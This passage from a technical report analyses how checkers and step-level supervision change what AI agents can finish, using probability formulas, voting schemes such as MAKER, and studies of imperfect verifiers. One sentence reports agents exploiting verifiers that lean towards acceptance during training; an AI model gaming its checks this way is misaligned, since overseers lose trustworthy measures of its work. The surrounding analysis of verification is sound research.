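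*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses "variance" in another sense. It divides a model's errors into bias, the tendency to pick a specific wrong answer, and variance, the tendency to pick inconsistently. An agent that gives a different wrong answer every time has high variance here, but its pass/fail variance on that task is zero because it always fails. The paper compares failures from variance to industrial accidents, and failures from bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. A filter can remove an occasional error, but it has no correct option to choose if the agent makes the same mistake every time.

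The balance between luck and task difficulty can change with a model's settings. Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, at two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens). At 0.8, most of the noise in the comparisons came from luck within questions. At 0.2, the total noise was similar, but most of it came from differences between questions. The same model may therefore behave more like Agent A at the higher temperature and more like Agent B at the lower one, and a filter would be more useful at the higher temperature.

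### How uneven real agents are

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, express the division as a single number, the share of the variance that lies between tasks:

ρ = Var(p) / [s(1 − s)]

It is 0 for Agent A and 1 for Agent B. They prove that with two or more attempts, coverage is below 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ whenever tasks differ in difficulty, and that spreading the difficulties further around the same average can only widen the gap. With unlimited attempts, coverage approaches the share of tasks the agent has any chance of solving.

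The gap can be very large. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined the results of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on 128 problems from MATH. On average, the model solved a problem in 27% of attempts. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have covered 96% of them. They actually covered 61%, mostly because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. By a rough calculation, ten attempts would cover 65% if the model never solved those 44 and found the other 84 equally hard.

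*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports even wider gaps for weaker models with 10,000 attempts. The table compares measured coverage with what the formula gives for equally hard tasks. CodeContests is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Model and tasks | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Coverage if tasks were equally hard | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 27% | 10 | 96% | 61% |
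| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 10,000 | almost 100% | 57% |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 10,000 | about 86% | 7.1% |

These agents fall between A and B. Repeated attempts help them a lot, but much less than their average success rates would suggest. A second model doesn't easily solve the problems that remain. Iyengar found that two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, tended to fail on the same MATH problems, and both failed more than 95% of the time on 38 of the 128.

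An agent that almost never solves a problem may still solve it if given enough attempts. With thousands of attempts per problem, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH reaches 98%, so it must have solved nearly all of the 44 at least once. Ten attempts are too few for these problems, but thousands are enough for most of them, provided that something can recognise the right answer. Even a complete failure does not prove that an agent has no chance. None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, but an agent with a success rate of 0.03% on a problem would still fail 10,000 times in a row about 5% of the time.

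### Removing the checker

Harding and Sharadin distinguish the claim that a model can do something from the claim that a user can do it with the model's help. The same distinction applies to an agent and its checker. The model's boundary is partly a matter of convention, and Harding and Sharadin suggest treating anything that stays fixed in every evaluation as part of the model. By that rule, an agent that never works without its checker forms a single system with it, as the factory line did with its inspectors. But if people sometimes run the agent unchecked, they also need to know what it can do alone.

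The obvious test is to measure the agent with the checker, then switch the checker off and measure again with the same settings on comparable tasks. Any gain that remains belongs to the agent rather than to the combination of agent and checker. The tasks must be new, since an agent that has memorised corrected solutions would otherwise seem to have learned a general skill.

Selection and redrawing leave the model unchanged, so we know in advance that the whole gain will disappear in the test. The test is more informative for an agent that was trained on step verdicts or keeps notes on past corrections, because such an agent may retain part of the gain.

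The agent alone should also be allowed to use the whole budget, but it then has to choose among its own attempts. Iyengar reports that taking the most common answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves about 43% of MATH problems, however many attempts the model makes, compared with the 98% coverage. For more than half of the problems, the agent therefore needs a checker that can recognise an uncommon right answer. For this reason, Bay and Yearick warn against treating coverage as the success rate of a deployed system.

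Removing a checker can also improve results. Iyengar describes an agent that resolved 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with one attempt each. When a language model screened the agent's patches and rejected those it rated less than 50% likely to be right, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt.

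A gain that remains after the checker is gone does not necessarily mean that the agent's reach has grown. Wu and colleagues compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, in which it earned rewards for correct answers. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, its success rate on one attempt rose from 12% to 96%. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, however, both versions solved all of them. The trained model is far better for anyone who wants a single answer, but a user with a checker and enough computing power could have obtained the same solutions from the original. (Researchers dispute how far this holds for reinforcement learning in general.)

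### Whether the distinction is only verbal

One can object that this dispute is about words. If a language model gives every text some probability, then every improvement is a rise in probability, and no natural point separates removing bad samples from adding ability. An agent whose chance of proving a theorem rises from one in a billion to nine in ten has gained a new ability by any ordinary standard.

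Li and Liu divide behaviours into basins, which the model produces regularly; tails, which are rare but appear if it makes many attempts; and barriers, which require a series of unlikely intermediate steps. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, and Li and Liu acknowledge that there is no unique way to measure accessible support, the range of behaviours a model can reach in practice. A behaviour behind a barrier for someone with 100 attempts may be in the tail for someone with a million. They also list process supervision and filtering partial solutions among the methods that can get an agent past a barrier, because both preserve useful intermediate steps that ordinary sampling would lose.

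Once the budget is fixed, the distinction has practical consequences that do not depend on how much the success rate rises. Suppose the budget is 1,000 attempts, with a perfect check of the finished results. If supervision raises an agent's success rate on a task from 12% to 96%, its reach is unchanged, because the agent was already almost certain to find a solution. If supervision raises the rate from one in a billion to 1%, the chance of finding a solution within the budget rises from one in a million to near certainty. An evaluator who tested the unsupervised agent 1,000 times would almost certainly detect the 12% ability and miss the one-in-a-billion one.

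In the rest of this report, step-level supervision extends a supervised system's reach if the system solves tasks that the agent would not have covered by using the same budget for complete attempts. The comparison uses a stated budget, which includes checking, and a stated probability of success, both the same for the system and the agent. Supervision extends the agent itself if the agent's own coverage grows to include such tasks and stays larger after the checker is removed. If the agent would have covered the tasks anyway, supervision has only removed unlucky attempts, however much the success rate improves.

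This standard is demanding because it compares the supervised system with an agent whose finished work is checked perfectly. Choosing among complete solutions, as the OpenAI reward model did, can never meet it. Supervision that intervenes before a solution is complete can, because the agent then continues from work it might not have produced in any of its complete attempts.

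## How checking every step lengthens the tasks an agent can finish

Intervening before a solution is complete can save an enormous amount of work. For example, suppose a task takes 50 steps, an agent gets each step right 90% of the time regardless of what came before, and one wrong step ruins the result. Suppose also that the supervisor has a checker that never makes a mistake. The supervisor can check only finished attempts and have the agent start again after every failure, or check each step and have the agent redo only the step that went wrong.

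### Redoing attempts and redoing steps

An attempt succeeds only if all 50 steps are right. The chance of this, which manufacturers call the rolled throughput yield, is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. An event with probability p takes 1/p tries on average to happen for the first time, so the agent needs an average of 1/0.9⁵⁰, or about 194, attempts. At 50 steps each, that is about 9,700 steps.

If the agent redoes single steps instead, each step takes 1/0.9 tries on average, so the whole task takes 50/0.9, or about 56 steps.

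As with rework in the factory, most of the saving comes from keeping the correct steps. If the supervisor checked every step but made the agent start over after each mistake, the agent would need about 1,930 steps. Checking adds work too, but redoing only the failed steps takes just 56 checks. Even if checking finished attempts took no work, each step check would have to take as much work as about 170 of the agent's steps before redoing whole attempts took less work overall.

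The gap widens quickly as tasks get longer:

| Steps in the task | Attempts needed | Steps taken, redoing attempts | Steps taken, redoing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 29 | 11 |
| 50 | 194 | 9,700 | 56 |
| 100 | 38,000 | 3.8 million | 111 |
| 200 | 1.4 billion | 280 billion | 222 |

Whether redoing wrong steps lets an agent finish tasks it otherwise couldn't depends on how many steps it can take. The agent here gets one step in ten wrong, with or without step-level supervision. With a limit of 100 steps, two complete attempts finish the 50-step task about 1% of the time, while redoing wrong steps finishes it almost every time. With 50,000 steps, 1,000 complete attempts would include a correct one more than 99% of the time, so step-level supervision would only save money by using fewer steps. On the 200-step task, complete attempts would still almost certainly fail within 50,000 steps,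 while redoing wrong steps would almost certainly succeed.

### The hardest step sets the cost

Real steps are not equally hard. If the agent gets step i right with probability pᵢ, the average number of steps it takes to finish an n-step task is:

Redoing attempts: n / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

Redoing steps: 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ

If an agent must restart the whole task whenever a step fails, each uncertain step multiplies the expected number of attempts. If it can redo just the failed step, each step adds its own retries to the total. For a task with n steps, the agent then needs between 1/p and n/p step tries on average, where p is the success rate on the hardest step.

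Suppose the agent gets one of the 50 steps right only once in 1,000 tries. Redoing whole attempts now takes about 8.7 million steps, while redoing individual steps takes about 1,054, of which 1,000 are tries at the hard step. Making the other 49 steps perfect would save only about five of those 1,054 steps. A second step this hard would multiply the total by 900 when redoing whole attempts, but only roughly double it when redoing individual steps.

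The number of steps in a task does not reliably predict whether a supervised agent can finish it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes that agents acting in physical or simulated spaces may fail after only a few steps, while web agents can still work reliably over a similar number.

If the agent has no chance of getting some step right, both formulas give an infinite amount of work, because the checker can only reject wrong versions of that step, not write a correct one. A one-in-a-trillion chance is just as much of an obstacle on any realistic budget.

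### The general results

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a very simple generator, which writes a string of D zeros and ones by tossing a fair coin for each. Only the all-zeros string is acceptable. The paper counts how many times an algorithm has to call the generator for its next symbol.

If the algorithm checks only finished strings, each attempt at a string of D symbols takes D calls and succeeds with probability 1/2ᴰ, so it needs D × 2ᴰ calls on average. If it checks every symbol and redraws the wrong ones, each symbol takes two calls on average, and the whole string takes 2D. For a string of 50 symbols, that is 100 calls instead of about 56 quadrillion.

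Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, express the difference with two numbers that apply to any generator. Let π be the distribution from which the agent draws its work, and π* the distribution the supervisor wants. When work simply passes or fails, π* is the agent's own distribution with the failures removed. The sequence-level coverage coefficient compares the two over complete solutions, and the action-level coefficient compares them one step at a time:

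C_seq = the largest value of π*(solution) / π(solution)

C_act = the largest value of π*(step | work so far) / π(step | work so far)

In the 50-step example, removing the failures makes each correct solution 194 times as likely, so C_seq is 194. It makes each correct step 1/0.9 times as likely, so C_act is 1.11. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the number of complete solutions an agent must draw grows in proportion to C_seq. If it redraws individual steps instead, the number of steps it must draw is at most roughly C_act times the length of the task, which in the example is 1.11 × 50, or 56 again. C_act is never larger than C_seq, and for a task of H steps C_seq can be 2ᴴ or more while C_act is no more than 2.

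They also prove that using finished results more cleverly does not, in general, avoid the need for a number of verdicts proportional to C_seq. In the proof, the good answers are a random subset of equally likely strings, so an algorithm that sees only verdicts on finished strings can only keep trying. Real tasks are usually easier. For example, a program that fails a test often produces an error message that points to the faulty line, and the proof does not cover supervisors who can use such clues.

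### When the ability is in the checker

The checkers in these theorems do much more than spot mistakes. Botta and colleagues define a process verifier as a function that accepts unfinished work if and only if some continuation would make it acceptable. On some tasks, providing such a perfect check is harder than finding the solution.

One example is the knapsack problem, where the task is to choose numbers from a list of whole numbers so that they add up exactly to a given target. Anyone can check a selection by adding it up. Finding a correct one is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of other difficult problems.

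A small example shows what the checker contributes. An agent has four parcels weighing 15, 9, 7 and 4 kg and must load exactly 20 kg. The only solution is to take all but the heaviest. If the agent considers the parcels from heaviest to lightest and tosses a coin to decide whether to take each one, it finds the solution without step checks once in 16 attempts on average.

If a coin toss selects the 15 kg parcel, a perfect progress check rejects the step, because no combination of 9, 7 and 4 makes up the missing 5 kg. It also rejects leaving the 9 kg parcel, because the last two weigh only 11 kg together. With this check, the agent reaches the solution after eight tosses on average. With 50 parcels and any reachable target, it would need at most 100 tosses on average, although there are about a million billion possible selections.

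All the ability to solve the knapsack problem is in the checker, since the coin only supplies candidates. To judge even the first step, the checker has to determine whether the remaining parcels can make up the remaining weight, which is another knapsack problem. Botta and colleagues point out that one could simply offer the checker every possible symbol at each position and keep one it accepts.

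A checker can produce a large saving without much ability. In the all-zeros example the saving is just as large, but the checker only has to recognise a zero. How much ability the checker contributes depends on how hard its verdicts are to produce.

A validity check on the parcels, which is easy to provide, confirms that the agent added the weights correctly and that the total is not above 20 kg. Taking the 15 kg parcel passes this check, but the agent can then no longer reach 20 kg, because the only parcel it can still add weighs 4 kg. With this checker, the coin-tossing agent still succeeds once in 16 attempts, as often as with no step checks.

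Dead ends are common in puzzles. In Checkers Jumping, n red checkers start at the left of a row and n blue ones at the right, with one empty cell between them. The aim is to swap the two groups. Checkers only move forward, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over one checker of the other colour into it. With two checkers on each side, the row starts as R R _ B B. After two legal slides by red checkers, it becomes _ R R B B, and no checker can move.

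In the 50-step example, a "right" step was correct and also brought the agent closer to the solution. A validity check gives the same saving only if every correct step leaves the task solvable and moves it forward, as when the agent follows a fixed procedure. Otherwise the agent has to work out for itself which correct steps lead to the solution, and the checker only catches incorrect ones.

A progress check may also need to account for what the particular agent can do. Botta and colleagues describe a generator that has a secret string of D − 1 bits. It picks its first D − 1 bits at random. If they match the secret, its last bit makes the number of ones even, and otherwise it makes the number odd. The task is to get the generator to write a string with an even number of ones. A checker that tests whether the bits so far *could* be extended to such a string doesn't help, because it accepts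 every bit before the last. Unless those bits happen to match the secret, it then rejects the last bit forever, because the generator never writes the other one. A checker that tested whether *this generator* could still succeed would reject each bit that departed from the secret, and would reach the solution in about 2D calls.

These theorems show how valuable a perfect progress check would be, but not that a supervisor can have one. Rohatgi and colleagues note that computing the true chance of success from an unfinished solution is typically intractable. Developers instead train models to estimate it, and these models' errors can build up over a long task.

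### A million steps without an error

Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk.

Language models that write out all the moves in one go do badly on larger versions of the puzzle. *Lost in Context* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved it 96% of the time with 6 disks, 55% with 8, 16% with 10 and 2% with 12. A constant success rate of 99.8% per move would give 60% with 8 disks and 13% with 10, close to the measured figures. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a similar explanation for results from models given an explicit algorithm for the puzzle. Their accuracy fell with the number of moves as one would expect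 if small random errors were accumulating, rather than if reasoning had collapsed.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their three-component system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model not trained to reason at length.

The system splits the task as finely as possible, so that each call to the model makes one move. The prompt contains the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. The prompt leaves out the rest of the history, so earlier mistakes in reasoning cannot confuse the model.

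The system then chooses each move by a vote. It calls the model repeatedly with the same prompt, counting identical answers as votes, until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3.

The system also discards suspicious answers before counting them, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. If an answer is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, the system rejects it and requests another. About one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with around one in a thousand of the shorter ones. The code that checks the format also does a small validity check, rejecting any position in which the 20 disks do not each appear exactly once.

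Apart from this, MAKER has no separate checker. The votes come from the same model that does the work, so they cannot add knowledge it lacks. They only filter out occasional errors at each step. Yet if the model makes one mistake in a thousand moves, its chance of completing the puzzle in a single unaided run is about one in 10⁴⁵⁶, and three votes per move cost about as much as three such runs. Removing noise from each step therefore greatly extended what the agent could do with the same budget.

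### How voting reduces the error rate

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and the same wrong answer otherwise. This is the worst case because the wrong votes aren't split among several answers. Voting stops when either answer is k votes ahead.

Take any sequence of votes in which the wrong answer wins. It contains a certain number of right votes, say a, and a + k wrong ones, so its probability is pᵃ(1 − p)ᵃ⁺ᵏ. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence in which the right answer wins, with probability pᵃ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ᵃ. The losing sequence is less likely than its mirror image by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. Every losing sequence has exactly one such partner, so the same factor applies to the totals:

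chance that the wrong answer wins / chance that the right answer wins = ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ

When the right answer nearly always wins, this ratio almost equals the error rate after voting, so the chance of getting all s steps right is approximately exp(−s × ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If p is 0.99, (1 − p)/p is 1/99. With k = 3, voting gets about one step in 970,000 wrong. Over 1,048,575 moves this comes to an average of 1.08 mistakes, so the whole run succeeds about 34% of the time. With k = 4 the average falls to 0.011 mistakes, and the run succeeds about 99% of the time. Each step takes about four votes instead of three, so a third more work raises the success rate from 34% to 99%. (MAKER could use k = 3 because its model was more accurate than this. For a 95% chance of success with k = 3, the model has to be wrong on fewer than about 0.36% of moves.)

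Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote allows a task about 99 times as long at the same reliability. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the total cost grows only slightly faster than that number.

Voting on longer stretches of work loses this advantage. Two 1,000-move answers match only if they agree on every move. At p = 0.99, voting on blocks of 1,000 moves would take about 23,000 times as much computation as voting on single moves, according to the formula that Meyerson and colleagues derive. As with redoing attempts, one early mistake wastes all the correct work in the same block.

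### What voting needs

The prompt gave the model a strategy. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move with another disk. Every step therefore had exactly one right answer, which led towards the solution, and the model never had to plan. Meyerson and colleagues chose this design to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. They note that models often suggest the same strategy themselves. Since models can also write a short program that solves the puzzle, the experiment is evidence of reliability over a long task rather than of an ability to solve a harder one.

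Voting also works only if the right answer is the most likely one. If the model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead makes this worse. With a perfect checker, the model would get the step right after two or three tries on average. Even a step that succeeds once in 1,000 tries would take about 1,000 tries on average with that checker, while more votes won't help if one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

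For majority voting to help, answers also have to match. *DIANOIA* (2026) found that voting among five samples added only 2 percentage points on a set of short Python problems, because many different programs can be correct and the votes are split among them.

Finally, the errors need to be nearly independent. A single step that the model consistently gets wrong ruins the whole run, even if its average error rate is low. Meyerson and colleagues tested for this by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong both times. In the full run, however, the model repeated errors on some steps more often than chance would predict, especially when the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Red-flagging reduced these repeated errors.

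Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. In its wrong answers, the model confused the bottom of a stack with the top and moved disk 13 onto disk 14, which was buried under ten smaller disks. Some of these answers put disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other. The system counted only exact matches, so this split the votes for the same mistaken move. The right answer won, but if the wrong answers had been slightly more consistent, they could have ended the run.

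Using a different model for each vote would help only if the models make different mistakes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of open-weight models from different families are correlated. For most of the correlations measured, its mathematical model predicts that a committee of agents that are each right 80% of the time would still have between 21% and 90% of a single agent's error rate, no matter how many members it had.

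### A puzzle where voting fails

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, again with the strategy in the prompt. With n checkers on each side, the puzzle takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, far fewer than a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. Using one call per move and a required lead of three votes, the reasoning model o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 checkers on each side (143 moves) and 16% with 12 (168 moves). With 13, it failed.

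On most steps o4-mini was almost never wrong, but with 12 or more checkers it failed more than half the time on a few hard steps. It usually chose the right move but left out one checker when copying a long run of identical red ones. Because the error was so consistent, voting kept selecting the same wrong board, and later calls could not correct it because each call received only the current board. In Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was at most about 8% on any step with up to 12 disks.

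Pushkin and Abbé conclude that this may be a limit of MAKER too, though they did not test its red-flagging and say the effect of red-flagging on such errors is unclear. It would probably help with this error, because a board with a missing checker is too short, and a program could reject it just as MAKER's code rejects a position with a missing disk. Voting could then choose among the remaining answers, most of which would presumably be right. An outside check like this adds information that more votes from the same model cannot provide.

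When the votes on a move disagree, their system asks the model for the next eight moves, both from the current board and from the one before it. It keeps only the sequences that agree with the moves already made, and tallies their predictions for the disputed move. A step that the model usually gets wrong when it starts there is often easier when it gets there from an earlier position. With 13 checkers on each side, this method raised o4-mini's success rate to 76%, but it used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone.

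Different models also tended to fail on different steps, so a mixture of models might get past some of them. Pushkin and Abbé did not test this.

Their results support MAKER's use of short, isolated calls in most cases, but GPT-5.2 did better on the larger puzzles when it could write many moves in one call and restart when it chose to. In a study of business decisions, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) similarly found that limiting an agent's context made its performance worse. In Towers of Hanoi, the current position and the last move contain everything needed for the next one, but an agent negotiating a contract may need to remember what somebody said 40 steps earlier.

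### Tasks without a given plan

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) is the closest extension of MAKER's voting to a different kind of work. A language model computed MD5, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, through 196 operations that each depended on earlier ones. One copy of the model kept track of the calculation and passed each operation to fresh copies, which did the arithmetic three times and took a majority vote. The copies computed the fingerprint without using an exact calculator for any of the values. But MD5 is a published algorithm, so the model again had a complete plan to follow.

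Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at removing the plan. In a smaller experiment with multiplication, some agents proposed ways of splitting a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the parts and combined them. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two 5-digit numbers and 95% of those with two 6-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but multiplication can be split in well-known ways, and it is easy to tell whether two answers are the same number. Two plans for a research project may be equally good but worded completely differently, and Meyerson and colleagues list this kind of inexact matching among the problems still to solve.

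Splitting a task helps much less when the model can't find good subgoals. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) tested three small open-weight models on writing short programs from example inputs and outputs. When Llama-3.1-8B had to choose its own subgoals, it solved 15 of 200 tasks instead of 5, but even the best of the three models solved only 20. These models are weak by current standards and had no special training for the task, so the results are little evidence of what stronger models could do.

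In formal mathematics, planning a proof may be easier than carrying it out. *Planning to Hammer* (2026) describes a theorem about graphs for which GPT-5.2 wrote eight complete proofs in Rocq, a program that checks proofs mechanically. All eight followed the same sound strategy as the human proof, but Rocq rejected them all because the strategy needed about ten supporting lemmas and the model could not write them all correctly in one go. Proving the lemmas separately would let the model keep each one that Rocq accepted and redo only the failures. Rocq reliably checks whether a lemma's proof is valid, but it cannot determine whether the lemma will be useful.

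## What happens when the checker makes mistakes

Rocq reliably rejects invalid proofs, but most process verifiers accept some wrong steps and reject some correct ones. Let τ be the share of correct work that a checker accepts, and f the share of wrong work. A perfect checker has τ = 1 and f = 0. False acceptances usually do more harm than false rejections because the agent can try again after a false rejection with some extra effort, but after a false acceptance the mistake stays and later steps build on it.

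### The precision ceiling

Suppose an agent gets a task right with probability p on each attempt, and the supervisor submits the first attempt that the checker accepts. An attempt is right and accepted with probability τp, and wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). Otherwise the checker rejects it and the agent starts again, which only postpones the outcome. If the agent can try as often as it likes, the chance that the submitted work is right is therefore:

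precision ceiling = τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

Iyengar gives the exact success rate for a limited number of attempts, N. Let s = τp + f(1 − p), the chance that the checker accepts any given attempt. Then:

success after N attempts = (τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

(Iyengar picks at random among the accepted attempts, which succeeds exactly as often as taking the first one.) The second factor is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt, which approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor is the ceiling, and it doesn't depend on N.

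An agent that solves a task 10% of the time will almost certainly succeed within 50 attempts if the checker is perfect. If the checker accepts 95% of correct attempts (τ = 0.95) and 20% of incorrect ones (f = 0.2), the agent's success rate can't exceed 35%, however many attempts it makes. It reaches 33% within ten attempts, and all later attempts together add less than two percentage points.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before checking, the odds that the work is right are p to 1 − p. Checking multiplies these odds by τ/f, which is 4.75 in this example, but only once, no matter how many attempts the agent makes.

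Majority voting among an agent's own answers also stops improving with more samples, as it did near 43% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, but for a slightly different reason. When the agent's most common answer is wrong, additional samples only make the vote more likely to select it.

Quality engineers studied the same problem long before language models. Their term "average outgoing quality" means the average share of defective items among those that leave inspection, so lower is better. In 1975 Case, Bennett and Schmidt derived formulas for it when inspectors make both kinds of mistake, under nine policies for rectifying what the inspectors find. If a factory inspects every item and scraps the rejects, the average outgoing quality is one minus the precision ceiling.

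Take the lathe that makes 4.6% of its shafts defective. An inspector with τ = 0.95 and f = 0.2 reduces the defective share of the shipped shafts to about 1%. But if the lathe is so badly set that only 1 shaft in 740 is good, more than 99% of the shafts that pass this inspector are defective. (A real inspector would notice grossly oversized shafts more often than slightly oversized ones, so this is too pessimistic.)

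The inspector's records also misstate the defect rate. *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025) gives the standard formula for the share of items that an inspector reports as defective, which in our notation is (1 − f)(1 − p) + (1 − τ)p. For the properly set lathe this is 8.4%, almost twice the true defect rate, and more than half of the rejected shafts are good. An evaluator who estimated an agent's process capability from a checker's verdicts would make the same error unless they corrected for τ and f.

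### Fifty steps with an erring checker

With a perfect checker, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time could finish a 50-step task almost every time. The table shows what happens if the checker has τ = 0.95 and f = 0.2 and the agent retries until the checker accepts.

| What the supervisor checks | Chance that the result is right | Average steps taken |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5% | 50 |
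| Finished attempts | 2.4% | 245 |
| Every step | 31% | 57 |

A checker that makes mistakes is much more useful on work that is probably right already. In the last two rows, the checker is equally accurate, and its acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is right by 4.75. For a finished attempt, that improves the odds from about 1 to 193 to about 1 to 41. For a single step, it improves them from 9 to 1 to about 43 to 1. Accepted steps are therefore wrong about once in 44 instead of once in ten, and 50 such steps are all right 31% of the time.

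Even so, the success rate now falls as the task gets longer, from 10% for 100 steps to 1% for 200. With a perfect checker, a longer task only took more work. This checker lets the agent finish tasks about 4.6 times as long at the same reliability, and the checker's error rates determine that multiple.

Reducing false acceptances helps far more than reducing false rejections. Lowering f from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the success rate on the 50-step task from 31% to 56%. Eliminating false rejections instead would raise it only to 33%. A 90% success rate would require f to be below 0.02. Something similar seems to happen in training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that agents exploited verifiers that erred towards acceptance, while verifiers that erred towards rejection only weakened the training signal.

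False rejections do little harm only if the agent has attempts left. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Iyengar's method for allocating a computing budget used no verifier when the agent had one attempt, a verifier with a lenient threshold when it had two, and a stricter threshold when it had four or more.

Whether this checker extends what the system can do depends on the required probability of success. Counting each check as one step, the supervised run takes about as many steps as two complete attempts, which would include a correct one only 1% of the time. With that many steps, step-level supervision clearly extends what the system can do if a 30% success rate is enough. But no number of steps raises the supervised system to 90%, whereas about 450 complete attempts would reach 90% with a perfect check of the finished work.

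Combining step checks with a final check gives the best results. If the final check is perfect and the agent starts again after each failed run, seven step-checked runs include a correct one more than 90% of the time, using about 400 steps instead of 22,000. The step checker's mistakes then lead to extra runs, but they no longer limit how reliable the result can be.

### Mistakes that repeat

The 31% figure depends on several independence assumptions. The agent's retry of a rejected step must be right 90% of the time, like the first attempt. An accepted mistake must ruin the result without changing the chance that later steps are right. The checker must also be equally likely to err at every step, whatever it decided before. This last assumption is the least realistic, since a mistake that convinces the checker once will probably convince it again.

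On average, the agent in every row of the next table gets 90% of steps right on the first try, and the checker accepts 95% of right steps and about 20% of wrong ones. The rows differ only in where the checker's false acceptances occur. In the last column, the supervisor checks each step twice and keeps it only if it passes both times.

| Where the checker accepts wrong steps | Success with one check | Success with two checks |
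|---|---|---|
| At any step, 20% of the time | 31% | 78% |
| Always at ten of the 50 steps, never at the others | 33% | 31% |
| Always at one step, which the agent gets right 1% of the time | 1% | 1% |

When the mistakes are independent, a second check more than doubles the success rate. When wrong steps at ten hard points pass the checker every time, one check works about as well as it does with independent mistakes, but a second slightly lowers the success rate because it rejects a few more right steps at those points while every wrong one still passes. In the last row, the agent is almost always wrong at the one step where the checker cannot detect mistakes, so the supervisor nearly always keeps a wrong step there. This is probably the most realistic of the three patterns, since steps that are hard to get right are often hard to judge.

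A benchmark that reports only average error rates cannot distinguish these cases. Repeated false rejections can be just as bad. If the checker rejects the right step every time, as an overseer might if they cannot understand it, only a wrong step can pass.

### Programs that pass flawed tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made the general argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, two years before Iyengar's formula. A checker's false acceptances put an upper limit on accuracy whatever the computing budget, because more attempts cannot reduce them. They tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original unit tests as the checker and much more extensive tests to determine which programs were correct.

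Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often than those by stronger models. Stroebl and colleagues point out that no number of attempts will let a cheaper, weaker model match a strong one if the strong model's success rate on a single attempt is higher than the share of the weaker model's passing programs that are correct. For this reason, several of the models they tested could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited sampling.

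They also gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even if computing was free. When the penalty was larger than 1, making no attempts was sometimes best.

More attempts can hurt here because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent solves half of the tasks 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, with τ = 0.95 and f = 0.2 as before. The checker soon accepts solutions to nearly all the easy tasks, and most of those solutions are right. Later attempts go mainly to the hard tasks, where most accepted solutions are wrong. By the fifth attempt, newly accepted solutions are wrong about four times as often as they are right.

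Iyengar's results on HumanEval are compatible with the finding about weaker models, although they seem to contradict it. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. For example, suppose the weak model writes a correct program 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. At Iyengar's rates, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

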